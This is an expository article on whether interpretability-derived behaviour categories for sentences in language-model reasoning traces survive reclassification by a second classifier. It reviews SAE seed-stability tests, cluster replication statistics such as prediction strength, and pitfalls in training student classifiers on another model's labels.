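# Do behaviour categories found by interpretability methods survive a second classifier?

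## What it means for a behaviour category to survive a second classifier

A reasoning trace is the text a language model writes while working towards an answer. Researchers sort the sentences in these traces into behaviour categories, which are groups of passages that do the same job in the reasoning. Two reasonable methods can sort the sentence "Wait, let me recompute 17 × 24" differently, one as checking, because the model is returning to an earlier result, and the other as computing, because a multiplication comes next. Interpretability research, which tries to explain what goes on inside trained models, produces many such categories. One way to find out which are real is to have a second classifier, trained or prompted independently of the first method, sort the same sentences.

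Even in published schemes, some sentences fit more than one category. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) used eight categories that people had drawn up in advance, including active computation, self checking and uncertainty management (which covers backtracking). Its example of self checking, "Let me verify: πr² = π × 5² = 25π. Correct.", also contains a calculation. The recomputing sentence above would arguably fit all three of those categories. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, labelled the sentences from the text and could give one sentence several tags, which allows for overlap but doesn't settle how to count it.

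### Units, representations and classifiers

A unit is the piece of behaviour that receives a label. It is usually a sentence, though some studies label a reasoning step, a whole trace or a feature inside the model. A unit's representation is the form in which a method receives it. The simplest representation is the text itself. A text embedding converts the text into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. Other representations use the model's activations, which are the long lists of numbers it computes at each layer as it processes text. A researcher can average these over a sentence to get one list per sentence.

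Clustering groups units by similarity, without using labels. K-means, a common clustering algorithm, divides units into a fixed number of groups by assigning each unit to the group with the nearest centre. A classifier assigns each new unit to one of a set of predefined categories.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to reconstruct each set of activations by combining a few directions from a limited set. Each learned direction can then serve as a category, and each sentence is assigned to the direction that is most active for it. *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (2025) explicitly assumes that each elementary reasoning behaviour corresponds to a direction in activation space, but the SAE will return directions even where this assumption is wrong.

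The source method is the analysis that first produced the categories and labelled the units. The second classifier is usually a linear probe, a text encoder or an LLM judge. A linear probe takes a model's activations as input and separates the categories with flat boundaries. A text encoder is a smaller language model, such as BERT, that researchers fine-tune on labelled examples to label new text. An LLM judge is a large language model prompted with descriptions of the categories and instructions to give a label or a rating.

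### Why the categories are in doubt

A clustering algorithm returns groups whether or not the data contain any. *Resampling Method For Unsupervised Estimation Of Cluster Validity* calls this "cluster tendency". Tests for structure are of limited help. *Clustering strategy and method selection* (2015) points out that a significant result for the data as a whole doesn't validate every cluster.

The strength of a test also depends on what the categories are compared with. In *Math Reasoning in LLMs is Organized by Approach, Not Topic*, Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues (2026) clustered whole reasoning traces using summaries of the model's activations and gradients. In all 40 combinations of eight models and five collections of maths problems, the K-means clusters were tighter and better separated than every one of 200 random partitions with the same cluster sizes. This is a weak test, because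 K-means groups points to make compact clusters and so would beat random partitions even on a featureless cloud of points.

Naming the groups doesn't settle whether they are meaningful, because a language model can name almost any group. Miller and Alexander (2024), in *Human-interpretable clustering of short-text using large language models*, sorted 38,639 Twitter biographies into clusters by several methods, and also assigned them at random to ten groups. They told ChatGPT to return "None" for any group without a meaning, but it never did. It named one random group "Diverse Political and Personal Interests". The name was accurate, since every biography came from someone who had recently mentioned Donald Trump, but it fit the other nine random groups equally well. *Using language models to label clusters of scientific documents* (2025) describes the same weakness in the usual procedure,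 which labels one cluster at a time and does nothing to rule out a label too vague to distinguish that cluster from the rest.

Stricter rules help judges distinguish real clusters from controls much better. Goudarzi and colleagues gave two LLM judges five traces from each cluster and the labels of neighbouring clusters, and let them answer that there was no coherent category. A cluster passed only if at least four of the five traces followed the approach in the label, and generic labels such as "algebraic manipulation" didn't count. The judges passed 82% and 77% of the real clusters, compared with 6% and 11% of control bundles.

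The comparison with the control was tilted towards the real clusters, though, because each real bundle held the five traces nearest its cluster's centre, while each control bundle mixed random traces from other clusters. Any five traces that are close together in activation space might also share an approach. So the result supports a link between closeness in activation space and method of solution, but it does not show whether the borders between clusters are in the right places, which is where a second classifier is most likely to disagree.

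### Three senses of survival

A category can survive a second classifier in three different senses:

- Recognition: the second classifier can pick out the category's members better than it can pick out the members of control groups, such as random groups of the same size.
- Agreement: the second classifier gives the same units the same labels.
- Stable finding: whatever researchers concluded from the original labels still holds with the new ones.

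An invented example shows how these differ. Suppose a source method labels 1,000 sentences, half from correct solutions and half from wrong ones. It labels 100 of them as checking, and the researchers conclude that correct solutions contain 1.5 times as much checking as wrong ones. Two other classifiers then label the same sentences.

| | Checking, in correct solutions | Checking, in wrong solutions | Source method's 100 checking sentences recovered |
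|---|---|---|---|
| Source method | 60 | 40 | – |
| Classifier A | 150 | 100 | 80 |
| Classifier B | 40 | 40 | 80 |

Classifier A recovers 80 of the 100 checking sentences and flags only 170 of the other 900, so it recognises the category. Agreement is still poor, because the source method gave other labels to 170 of the 250 sentences that A labels as checking. The finding survives because A's counts have the same three-to-two ratio. Classifier B agrees closely with the source method, giving 980 of the 1,000 sentences their old label. But the finding disappears because the 20 sentences that B moves to computing all come from correct solutions (perhaps they all begin "Wait, let me recompute").

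Raw counts of matching labels can also hide the loss of a rare category. If only 10 of the 1,000 sentences were labelled "checking", a classifier that never used that label could still match on the other 990. Researchers therefore subtract the agreement expected by chance. Cohen's kappa does this for two sets of labels with the same category names, and the adjusted Rand index (ARI) does it for two groupings whose names need not match. Both measures are 1 for full agreement and 0 for chance agreement.

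One example of recognition is the linear probe that Bogdan and colleagues trained on a reasoning model's activations to reproduce GPT-4o's labels. It reached a macro-F1 of 0.71, a score between 0 and 1 that accounts for both missed members and false alarms in each category and averages the results over the categories. Because humans devised the categories, the probe's success shows that the activations carry information about them, but it is not evidence that the model itself divides its reasoning into those eight parts.

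A second classifier can recognise a category that the model never learned, so recognition scores also need the right control. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on the activations of Pythia language models and of copies with randomised weights. A language model explained each SAE feature, then used the explanation to try to tell correctly marked examples of the feature from incorrectly marked ones. In many settings, the scores for the randomised models were similar to those for the trained ones, probably because the randomised models' features tended to respond to one or a few particular word fragments, which made them easy to describe and spot.

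*Surprising Success, Repeated Failure* (2026) reports a case where two classifiers agreed. GPT-6.1-Sol grouped summaries of solutions to competition maths problems by strategy, and Claude Opus 5.5 repeated the grouping. The mean ARI across problems was 0.72. These categories came from a language model reading text, without using model internals. Both models read the same summaries, so anything the summaries left out or distorted affected both groupings.

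### Rerunning the method and checking the names

Two other tests resemble reclassification but measure different things. In the first, researchers rerun the source method with a new random seed, the number that sets its random starting point.

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tested whether an SAE finds the same categories when it is retrained. They trained a 15-category SAE five times on sentence activations from Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B, an open reasoning model, and used a language model to name the categories. They then paired off the categories between every two runs. A pair counted as a match if the cosine similarity of its two directions was above 0.7, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. On average, 93.3% of the categories matched, compared with the roughly 30% they cite for large SAEs.

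That apparent stability may be misleading. In the same paper, Venhoff and colleagues compared different categories within a single SAE and found cosine similarities consistently near 1. If that was also true of these five SAEs, a threshold of 0.7 would accept many wrong pairings along with the right ones.

Counting how many units keep their group avoids this problem. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) does this for K-means categories of reasoning units, built from the words in each unit. Ten additional runs from different starting points gave a median ARI of 0.660 for addition problems and 0.695 for subtraction, so a fair number of units changed groups when only the starting point changed. Such figures help in interpreting a reclassification test, because a new grouping by another method is unlikely to match the source labels more closely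 than the source method's own reruns do. A classifier trained on the labels of one run can match them more closely, but only because it also learns the groupings that depend on that run's starting point.

High stability doesn't make a category meaningful, either. Miller and Alexander ran each of their clustering methods with 50 seeds. The most stable was doc2vec, an older text-embedding method, which scored 0.91 on a chance-corrected measure of agreement between runs. Yet human reviewers rated its clusters below the random groups. Among other things, it had grouped biographies that used rare words.

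In the second test, people judge whether the category names sound right. Venhoff and colleagues had a person title the 15 categories from example sentences, without seeing the language model's titles. Eight titles matched exactly, six matched partly, and one conflicted. This tests only descriptions of a sample, and even a partial match can hide a real difference, though they take the result as strong validation. The person's "Calculate physical properties" and the model's "Applying Known Formulas" counted as a partial match, yet a sentence that applies a formula from probability theory fits only the model's title. People also repeated the LLM judges' grading tasks, which included deciding whether single sentences fitted a category. Overall agreement between people and judges was only 0.45 to 0.52, on measures where 1 is perfect, so categories can evidently have plausible names even when agreement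 about which sentences fit them is moderate. Agreement rose to 0.80 or more for well-defined categories.

### What depends on the labels

Claims about how reasoning models work are often averages over categories. Bogdan and colleagues estimated how much each sentence mattered by sampling 100 continuations with the sentence and 100 without it, then measuring how far the final answers shifted. On average, planning and uncertainty-management sentences shifted the answers more than fact-retrieval or computation sentences did. Relabelling "Wait, let me recompute" from uncertainty management to computation would change both averages, and could change the ranking if such sentences are common and influential.

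Monitoring has the same weakness. Safety researchers already study reasoning traces for signs of misbehaviour, and a monitor could track how often a model checks its work. Suppose the model's traces contain 330 computing sentences and 70 checking sentences in every 1,000 (computation made up 32.7% of the sentences that Bogdan and colleagues labelled). A classifier that catches all the checking but mislabels one computing sentence in ten as checking will report 103 checking sentences, almost 50% too many. A constant error of that size might be tolerable to someone watching for changes over time. But if the error rate differs between two models, say because one writes "wait" more often, the monitor will report a difference in checking even when both check equally often.

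## How interpretability methods produce behaviour categories

Venhoff and colleagues wanted to know whether training a language model to reason teaches it new ways of reasoning, or only when to use the ones it already has. They needed a list of these ways of reasoning, which they derived from the activations of nine reasoning models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters rather than writing it themselves. Their procedure has half a dozen steps, and a different but equally reasonable choice at any of them could have produced different categories.

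### From sentences to directions

The models first wrote reasoning traces for questions from MMLU-Pro, a set of exam-style questions on many subjects. A simple rule then split the traces at each full stop, question mark or exclamation mark, which gave 430,122 sentences from 12,102 prompts, or about 36 per prompt. Some of the splits are odd. One published example begins "Moore, a prominent philosopher", presumably because the rule cut the sentence after the initials of G. E. Moore. Punctuation can also change which behaviours a sentence contains. "Wait, let me recompute 17 × 24" is one sentence that mixes checking with computing, but a full stop after "Wait" would make it two, the first containing only a hesitation.

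Venhoff and colleagues then recorded the activations for every token (a word or part of a word) at one layer of the model and averaged them over each sentence. Every token has equal weight, so a single "Wait" has little effect on the average for a long sentence unless the activations of later tokens also reflect it. They tried six layers spread across each model and chose layer 4 of 28 for one model and layer 38 of 48 for another.

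The averaged activations went into a sparse autoencoder. For a sentence with activation vector x, the SAE computes

z = TopK(W_enc (x − b_enc))

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

and training adjusts the weights to make the reconstruction error as small as possible:

L = ‖x − x̂‖²

The encoder matrix W_enc has one row per direction and gives each direction a score for the sentence. TopK keeps the k largest scores and sets the rest to zero. The decoder then rebuilds x by multiplying each remaining direction, a column of W_dec, by its score and adding the results. The vectors b_enc and b_dec are learned constants. Venhoff and colleagues set k to 3, assuming that a sentence belongs to one to three categories. They tried dictionaries of 5 to 50 directions, far fewer than the thousands in most SAEs in interpretability research, so each direction has to cover a broad group of sentences.

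The loss has no term for behaviour, so training favours any direction that reduces the error over many sentences. A direction that tracks the subject of a question can do this as well as one that tracks the function of a sentence. Seven of the nine final sets contain a category for legal reasoning, such as "Issue Spotting" or "Recalling Legal Doctrines". These groups may be useful, but they partly track which questions were about law. A rare behaviour may not get its own direction.

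Venhoff and colleagues chose the layer and the number of directions by testing all sixty combinations of six layers and ten dictionary sizes for each model and having LLM judges score the resulting categories. Scores levelled off at around 10 to 20 categories overall, and the sets they chose have between 5 and 15. This selection favours categories that a language model can recognise from text. If an LLM judge later serves as the second classifier, some of its success will be due to that selection.

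### From active directions to named categories

Up to three directions are active for each sentence, but the label comes only from the strongest. Suppose the recomputing sentence scores 2.1 on a computing direction, 2.0 on a checking direction and 0.6 on a planning direction (these numbers are invented). Its label is "computing", but a slightly lower computing score or a slightly higher checking score would change it to "checking". A second classifier that answered "checking" would be counted as wrong, even though the SAE scored the two directions almost equally.

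When Venhoff and colleagues later used the categories to steer base models, they labelled single tokens instead of sentence averages, again by the strongest direction. The SAE had learned its directions only from sentence averages. Their conclusions about training therefore depend on labels assigned to a different representation from the one that produced the categories, and a token may not get the same label as the sentence around it.

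o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, named the categories. For each one, it received the 100 highest-scoring sentences and 100 random members, and wrote a title and a description of what the category includes and excludes. This step brings in assumptions about what the groups mean, because the prompt presents the sentences as a cluster with a similar role and gives the model no option to answer that they have nothing in common. Venhoff and colleagues argue that the step brings in no assumptions about how models reason, since the SAE has already formed the groups, but this is right only about which sentences belong together.

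The prompt could also include five example categories. Across models, the published descriptions often exclude the same five or so things: planning, uncertainty, hypotheses, assumptions and definitions. These exclusions probably come from the examples. An LLM judge that works from the descriptions will apply the exclusions, although the SAE did not use them to group the sentences.

Four of the published sets show how much the place of checking can vary:

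| Reasoning model | Layer | Directions | Categories that cover checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 38 | 5 | Metacognitive Markers (also covers "Hmm" and "Let me think") |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 6 | 15 | Self-Checking; Result Confirmation |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 4 | 15 | Reevaluation Signals; Validating reasoning steps |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B | 20 | 10 | None |

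Both the models and the settings differ, so we can't tell from the table which difference is responsible. Still, the recomputing sentence would have to go under computation in the last set, and in the first it would share a category with every other pause for thought. Categories within a set can be just as hard to tell apart. In the Llama set, the description of Self-Checking lists "Let me double-check" as a typical phrase, while "I should double-check" appears under Expressing Uncertainty.

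### RISE: a larger dictionary and human labels

*Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* also trains SAEs on the steps of reasoning traces, but makes different choices almost throughout. Its method, called RISE, splits a trace at a newline marker and represents each step by the activations at the marker itself, with no averaging. The main experiments used one small model's solutions to 500 maths problems. The dictionary has 2,048 directions, and the loss has no fixed limit on how many can be active, only a penalty for each one that is:

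L = ‖ĥ − h‖² + λ‖z‖₀

Here h is the step's activation vector, ĥ is its reconstruction, ‖z‖₀ is the number of non-zero scores, and λ, set to 0.002, sets the penalty for each active direction.

GPT-5 read the text of each step and labelled it as reflection (re-examining earlier steps), backtracking (switching to a new approach) or other. The researchers then looked up which of the 2,048 directions were most active for each label, without naming them all. The directions therefore come from model internals, but reflection and backtracking come from a human scheme that GPT-5 applied to text. A second classifier that reproduced the reflection labels would confirm that GPT-5's labelling is repeatable, but would reveal little about the SAE.

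On a two-dimensional map of the dictionary, the directions for reflection and backtracking formed compact regions, while those for other steps were scattered. Reflection and backtracking were separated much more clearly from the other steps than from each other, so classifiers are likely to disagree near the border between the two.

RISE also searched for directions that make the model more confident about its next token, without using the behaviour labels. Some of these directions lay in the reflection and backtracking regions. Steering with the confidence directions cut reflection steps on problems from the 2025 AIME, a maths competition, from 90.5 to 33.8, and backtracking steps from 35.5 to 5.9. So the same part of the dictionary could reasonably be labelled reflection or low confidence, depending on how one searches it.

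The researchers checked GPT-5's labels against those from two other language models and a keyword list, which included "wait" and "hold on" for reflection and "alternatively" for backtracking. Every pair of methods agreed on more than 85% of steps. The high agreement with the keyword list suggests that much of the distinction between categories lies in the wording. However, these are raw percentages, which would also be high if most steps were labelled "other".

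RISE also includes a proof that an SAE can recover a model's true directions, apart from their order and scale. The proof assumes that no two true directions have a cosine similarity above some limit μ and that at most k of them are active at once. Even without noise, (2k − 1)μ must be less than 1, so μ has to be below 0.2 when k is 3. Nobody can observe the true directions, so the researchers checked these assumptions on the directions their SAE had learned, which assumes part of the conclusion. The directions for Venhoff and colleagues' categories would fail this check by a wide margin, because the cosine similarities between them are close to 1.

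### The seed test and its missing baseline

Those high cosines also weaken the evidence that the categories are stable. Venhoff and colleagues retrained a 15-direction SAE at layer 16 of Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B with five seeds, but the published categories for this model come from a ten-direction SAE at layer 20. The five runs stopped after between 17 and 35 passes through the data and reached almost identical losses, between 0.693 and 0.695.

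The Hungarian algorithm, which finds the best one-to-one pairing, matched the directions for each of the ten pairs of runs. The average match rate was 93.3%, or 14 of 15 directions, with a range of 12 to 15. The mean cosine was 0.886.

The cosines near 1 within a single SAE are between decoder directions. If the SAE tested across seeds was like the others, and if the matching also used decoder directions, a category resembles the other categories in its own run more than it resembles its supposed counterpart in another run.

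A cosine of 0.886 corresponds to an angle of about 28 degrees, and the threshold of 0.7 to about 46. If a category in one run is 28 degrees from its counterpart in another, any neighbour within 18 degrees of the counterpart (a cosine above 0.95) is at most 46 degrees from the original category, so it would pass as a match too. When the cosines between categories in the same run are all near 1.0, almost any pairing would pass, including a random one.

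The problem may be slightly less severe than that. Ten of the 150 matched pairs fell short of the threshold, which suggests that at least some directions were distinct from the others. The matching may also have used the encoder's rows, which could be better separated, but this is unclear from the description of the test.

A baseline would show whether the test is informative. One option is to count how many of the 225 possible pairs of directions between any two runs have a cosine above 0.7. If 200 pairs do, rather than only the 14 or so matched ones, the test isn't informative. Another option is to measure the cosine between each direction and its nearest neighbour in the same run. Venhoff and colleagues give neither figure for the SAE they tested, so 93.3% isn't strong evidence that different runs found the same categories.

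The contrast with 30% for large SAEs does not supply the missing evidence. The 30% comes from *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025), which compared SAEs with about 131,000 directions on Llama 3 8B. It counted a feature (a learned direction) as shared only if matching by encoder and matching by decoder gave it the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7 both times. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports this strict count alongside a looser one, the share of features that have any decoder partner above 0.7. The seed test used a single matching, which is less demanding than the strict count, but this probably explains little of the difference from 30%, because Paulo and Belrose found that the encoder and decoder similarities largely went together.

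It matters more whether the threshold separates two distinct groups. In a pair of SAEs with about 33,000 directions each, Paulo and Belrose found that the cosines of matched features formed a high group and a low group, and 42% of the features counted as shared. In one matched pair with a cosine of 0.75, both features responded to percent signs. In another, with a cosine of 0.44, one feature responded to abbreviated place names in legal citations and the other to punctuation marks. So 0.7 was a sensible threshold for separating features with a real counterpart from features without one. No one has shown that the 15 reasoning categories produce two such groups.

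Venhoff and colleagues point out that Paulo and Belrose found more overlap between seeds with smaller dictionaries. High stability with 15 directions is therefore plausible, even if the seed test can't establish how high it is.

### Unstable features and unstable sets

More recent work on large SAEs suggests that a failed match doesn't always mean a run found something different. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, changing only the seed. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Many features reappeared almost every time, but a smaller group almost never did. Features in this smaller group tended to respond to surface details. The word "substring" occurred in 39% of their automatically written explanations, compared with 11% for stable features.

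Together, though, these unstable features filled nearly the same region of activation space in every run, but the SAE divided that region differently each time. If reasoning categories behave similarly, every run might find a region for reconsidering earlier work but divide it differently between checking, doubt and backtracking. RISE's weak separation between reflection and backtracking would be consistent with this, though GPT-2's features are very different from reasoning steps.

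Crowding in a dictionary also seems to matter for stability. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that about 64% of features were stable across seeds with k = 64, 56% with k = 128 and almost none with k = 256. It also uses a single run to predict which features will be stable. Its "neighbor crowding" statistic, which judging by its name reflects how closely other features surround a given one, reached an AUROC of between 0.81 and 0.86 on its own. AUROC measures how well a score separates two groups, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The spacing of directions within one run therefore helps predict stability, but the seed test of the reasoning categories did not include it.

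Features can also be compared by their effect on the output. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends reporting how many matched pairs pass a test of this effect, alongside how many have a high cosine. It does not settle whether a feature that passes would also be given the same name in the other run, the question that matters most for behaviour categories.

A sentence's label depends on which directions are active together, and this set can change while every direction stays fixed. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) examined such sets in pretrained SAEs. They grouped words by the number of active features the words shared, then compared the groups with human categories, such as birds. The groups matched the human categories no better than groups based on the raw activations, and in many settings the best match was slightly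 worse.

In another experiment, Bolik and colleagues compared "This is a shovel" with versions that added adjectives, such as "yellow". If features worked like a list of properties, the features active on the word "shovel" would all remain and some new ones would appear. The researchers measured the share of the original features that disappeared. They found a substantial mismatch between how much people thought the concept had changed and how much the set of features changed.

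Bolik and colleagues note that some loss is unavoidable in a Top-K SAE, because a newly active feature has to displace another. With k = 3, a sentence that checks a result, computes a number and draws a conclusion already fills all three places, so if the model also expresses doubt, one of the other behaviours has to drop out. A sentence can therefore lose its checking label because something else was added to it, even though the checking is still in the text. Bolik and colleagues tested noun phrases, so how often this happens in reasoning traces is unknown.

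### What every run has in common

Even a seed test with a proper baseline would vary only the starting point of training. All five runs used the same model, the same sentences split by the same rule, the same averages from the same layer, and the same numbers of total and active directions. If averaging blurs the difference between checking and computing, it does so in every run. If fifteen directions are too few to give backtracking its own category, all five runs will merge it with something else, and the merged category will look stable. Categories that follow the subject of the question would also recur, because every run uses the same law questions.

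A match between directions also doesn't show that sentences keep their labels. Two directions 28 degrees apart can rank the same sentences differently, and when a sentence's top two scores are close, a small shift is enough to change its label. The search over layers and dictionary sizes has already covered Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B at layer 16 with fifteen directions and at layer 20 with ten. Running the same sentences through those two SAEs and comparing the labels would test the choice of layer and dictionary size together, without any new traces.

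## How a reclassification test is designed

In a reclassification test, a second system labels the same sentences using a different method, and researchers compare its labels with the originals. This differs from running the sentences through an SAE with a different layer or dictionary size, which changes only a setting or two of the source method. The meaning of a reclassification result depends mostly on whether the second system learns about the categories from labelled examples, from written definitions or not at all.

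### Three designs

| Design | What goes in | What comes out | Sense of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on labels | Sentences with the source method's labels | Predicted labels for held-out sentences, which the classifier has not seen | Recognition |
| Definitions only | Names and descriptions of the categories, plus unlabelled sentences | Labels from the same list of categories | Agreement |
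| Fresh categories | Unlabelled sentences | A second set of categories, to match with the first | Agreement, without shared names |

Researchers can also use any of these designs to test whether a finding is stable, by repeating the original analysis with the new labels. Training a classifier on the source method's labels is the weakest design for this. If the source method wrongly labels many computing sentences as checking, the classifier will probably do the same, and a finding that rests on the mistake will survive.

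One design trains a classifier on the existing labels, as Bogdan and colleagues did when they trained a linear probe to reproduce GPT-4o's labels. A good score shows that the classifier's input contains something that correlates with the label. A poor score is harder to interpret, because the classifier may have had too few examples or an input that lacked the relevant information.

*Agentic Clustering* (Löwe and Silcock, 2026) describes a system for sorting large collections of text. Language models read samples of the texts and write the categories, without using model internals. In the last step, another model sorts the whole collection using definitions only. Its prompt contains the name and description of each category but none of the texts that led to it, and the model can answer "none". Each description must define a concept that a newcomer could apply, without referring to particular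 texts.

Before that last step, an "auditor" model applies the categories to texts that no earlier step has used and rates its confidence in each assignment from 1 to 5. Categories that average below 3 count as weak, and the system may merge, split or redefine them. Such revision is sensible when the aim is to build good categories, but in a reclassification test the definitions have to stay fixed once the second classifier starts work. Otherwise researchers could keep rewriting them until the labels matched.

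Even with fixed definitions, a category can fail the test because its description is poor. For example, a judge could confuse Self-Checking with Expressing Uncertainty, two categories from Venhoff and colleagues whose descriptions overlap, even if the SAE separates them cleanly.

The most demanding design has the second method derive its own categories without being given the first set. A match is impressive under this design, but a mismatch may only mean that the two methods divide the same behaviour differently. For example, one method might have a single category for checking, while the other separates checking a calculation from rereading the question. Both are reasonable, but one-to-one matching would count every sentence in one of the two smaller categories as a disagreement.

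### The statistics of cluster replication

Statisticians were already testing clusters in a similar way in 1989, when Breckenridge called his version "replication analysis". *Stability-Based Model Selection* (Lange, Braun and colleagues, 2002) describes the procedure. Researchers cluster one set of data, train a predictor on the cluster labels, and use it to label a second set. They then cluster the second set from scratch and compare the two sets of labels. The main difference is that replication analysis uses the same clustering method on new data, whereas a reclassification test uses a new method, often on the same data.

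Tibshirani and Walther (2005), in *Cluster Validation by Prediction Strength*, turned the comparison into a single number. They cluster a training set and a test set separately, each into k clusters. They then assign every test point to the nearest training centre and calculate

ps(k) = min over j of [ 1 / (n_j (n_j − 1)) ] × Σ D(i, i′)

Here j runs over the test clusters, n_j is the number of points in cluster j, and the sum covers all ordered pairs of different points i and i′ in that cluster. D(i, i′) is 1 if the two points are also assigned to the same training centre, and 0 otherwise.

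Suppose a test cluster contains ten sentences, and classifying them by the training centres puts eight in one cluster and two in another. Of the 45 possible pairs, 28 stay together in the group of eight and one in the group of two, which gives a score of 29/45, or 0.64. If only one sentence had moved, the score would have been exactly 0.8. Tibshirani and Walther suggest choosing the largest k for which the prediction strength is above a threshold of 0.8 to 0.9, which worked well for well-separated clusters in their simulations.

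Counting pairs removes the need to match training clusters to test clusters. The formula also takes the minimum over clusters, so one unstable category lowers the score even if the other fourteen are stable. A version for single points gives the share of the other points in a point's cluster that remain grouped with it. In Tibshirani and Walther's example, the points with low scores lie where two clusters overlap, so this version could pick out borderline sentences in a reasoning trace, such as "Wait, let me recompute".

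The two groupings can come from different methods, so researchers could use the formula to compare SAE categories with, for example, those from clustered text embeddings. They should then calculate it in both directions. The formula only checks whether pairs from one grouping stay together in the other, so a second method that put every sentence into one category would score a perfect 1. RDocumentation's page for an R implementation describes calculating it both ways and averaging the results.

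The same weakness limits what replication can show. Tibshirani and Walther divide a clustering's error into bias, the pairs of points it wrongly joins, and variance, the pairs it wrongly splits. Prediction strength is one minus the variance. It leaves out the bias, which they could not estimate well without knowing the true groups, so a method that always merges two real groups can score highly. Lange and colleagues found a similar problem in artificial data with three groups, where a solution that merged the two smaller ones was also fairly stable.

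In *Stability-Based Validation of Clustering Solutions* (2004), Lange and colleagues grouped 72 leukaemia samples by gene activity and found that a division into three clusters was the most stable. They could check the clusters against the known types of leukaemia, and 66 of the samples matched. Reasoning traces have no diagnosis to check against. The paper describes its stability measure as a classification risk, meaning the expected rate of wrong labels, but the "right" labels are the ones the clustering algorithm produced.

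### Choosing the classifier

Lange and colleagues argue that a badly chosen predictor makes a clustering look less stable than it is, but can't make an unstable one look stable. A low score could therefore come from either the clustering or the predictor, so they recommend a predictor that works like the clustering method. For K-means, that is a nearest-centre rule. For methods that link each point to its neighbours, they suggest a classifier that uses the nearest labelled points.

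Lange and colleagues used points arranged in three rings to show what goes wrong when the classifier cannot represent the clusters. A clustering method that follows chains of neighbouring points found the rings, and their own measure, with a nearest-neighbour predictor, correctly indicated three clusters. Prediction strength and another replication method gave the wrong number because their classifiers, in the versions Lange and colleagues ran, could draw only straight boundaries and so could not separate the rings.

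For SAE categories, the closest match is a linear classifier trained on the same averaged activations. Because the SAE's own scores are linear, this classifier could in principle copy its labels perfectly, so a high score would be little evidence about the categories, though a low one would reveal a fault in the training or the data. A text encoder is less similar to the SAE, so its success is more informative but its failure is more ambiguous. The statisticians wanted a similar classifier because they were testing the effect of new data. A reclassification test also needs a dissimilar one, because it tests whether the categories depend on the method.

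### What the two classifiers may share

A match between two classifiers counts for less if they have a lot in common:

- Training units: a classifier that has already seen a sentence with its label can remember it. Lange and colleagues insist on separate halves of the data because shared points can raise stability artificially.
- Labels: a classifier trained on another's labels learns its mistakes too.
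- Base model: two LLM judges built on the same model are likely to misread the same sentences.
- Input: if both classifiers read the same summaries, as in *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure*, they miss the same details.
- Prompt: instructions pass on decisions about borderline cases.
- Exemplars: a judge that sees sample sentences may match their wording and ignore the definition.

No test can avoid all overlap with the source method. A classifier trained on the method's labels shares those labels, and a definitions-only judge has to see the definitions. Researchers can state what their classifiers share with the source method, and use at least one that shares no labels, base model or exemplars with it.

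### Why a student is not a second opinion

In *Step-Tagging Early-Stopping*, Belkhiter, Tirupathi and colleagues (2026) wanted to cut reasoning short once a model was only rechecking its answer, so they needed to recognise types of reasoning step as the model wrote them. They used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to label 6,897 steps from two reasoning models without a preset list of labels. It produced 162 different labels for one model's steps and 179 for the other's, which the researchers merged by hand into 13 categories, including verification, exploration and self-talk. The categories were therefore based on the text of the steps, not on model internals.

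GPT-4o-mini then labelled steps with the 13 categories, but at almost a second per step it was too slow for live use. Belkhiter and colleagues therefore trained seven BERT classifiers, each to copy its labels for one category. Micro-F1, which for a yes-or-no label equals the share of correct answers, ranged from 0.88 to 0.99. A high micro-F1 is weak evidence of accuracy on rare categories such as heuristics, which made up less than 1.5% of the labels, because a classifier can score well by almost always answering no. Macro-F1, which gives members and non-members equal weight, averaged only 0.69 for heuristics.

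BERT was trained on GPT-4o-mini's labels, so it can score well by reproducing GPT-4o-mini's mistakes. Belkhiter and colleagues take its strong scores as validating their categories because BERT could tell the step types apart. But if GPT-4o-mini labels every step that begins with "Wait" as verification, including those where the model merely switches approach, BERT will learn to do the same, and the two will agree on these steps because they share the mistake. When they disagree, it is usually only because BERT has failed to learn part of how GPT-4o-mini assigns labels.

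The same paper also reports a better test, in which GPT-4o-mini and three other language models each labelled 1,000 steps several times. The test used each model's most consistent label for each step. Cohen's kappa between GPT-4o-mini and the larger GPT-4o was 0.601, compared with 0.457 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.392 for Mixtral 8x22B, both open models. Kappa and F1 are on different scales, so they can't be compared directly, but the categories look far less consistent when another model applies them than when a student copies them.

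### Keeping traces together

A classifier can also score well by recognising which trace a sentence came from. Sentences in one trace share numbers, variable names and a topic, and models often repeat themselves almost word for word. If the training data includes "x = −3 gives zero, so that works" labelled as checking, a held-out sentence about x = −3 from the same trace is easy to label.

Splitting the data at random by sentence almost inevitably puts neighbouring steps from the same trace in both the training and held-out data. One of the models in *Step-Tagging Early-Stopping* wrote about 95 steps per problem on MATH500, a set of competition maths problems, so almost every step has two neighbours. If 80% of the steps are randomly assigned to training, a held-out step with two neighbours has a 96% chance of having at least one of them in the training data. All the steps of a trace should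 therefore go on the same side of the split, as should different attempts at the same problem.

*TRACES* (Belkhiter, Tirupathi and colleagues, 2026), by the same researchers, uses a simplified classifier with three classes: "constructive" steps, such as restating the problem; "evaluative" steps, such as verification; and everything else. The researchers also trained classifiers for two additional models, but they described the split only as a random 80:20 division of the annotated data, which would allow leakage if the data were divided by step.

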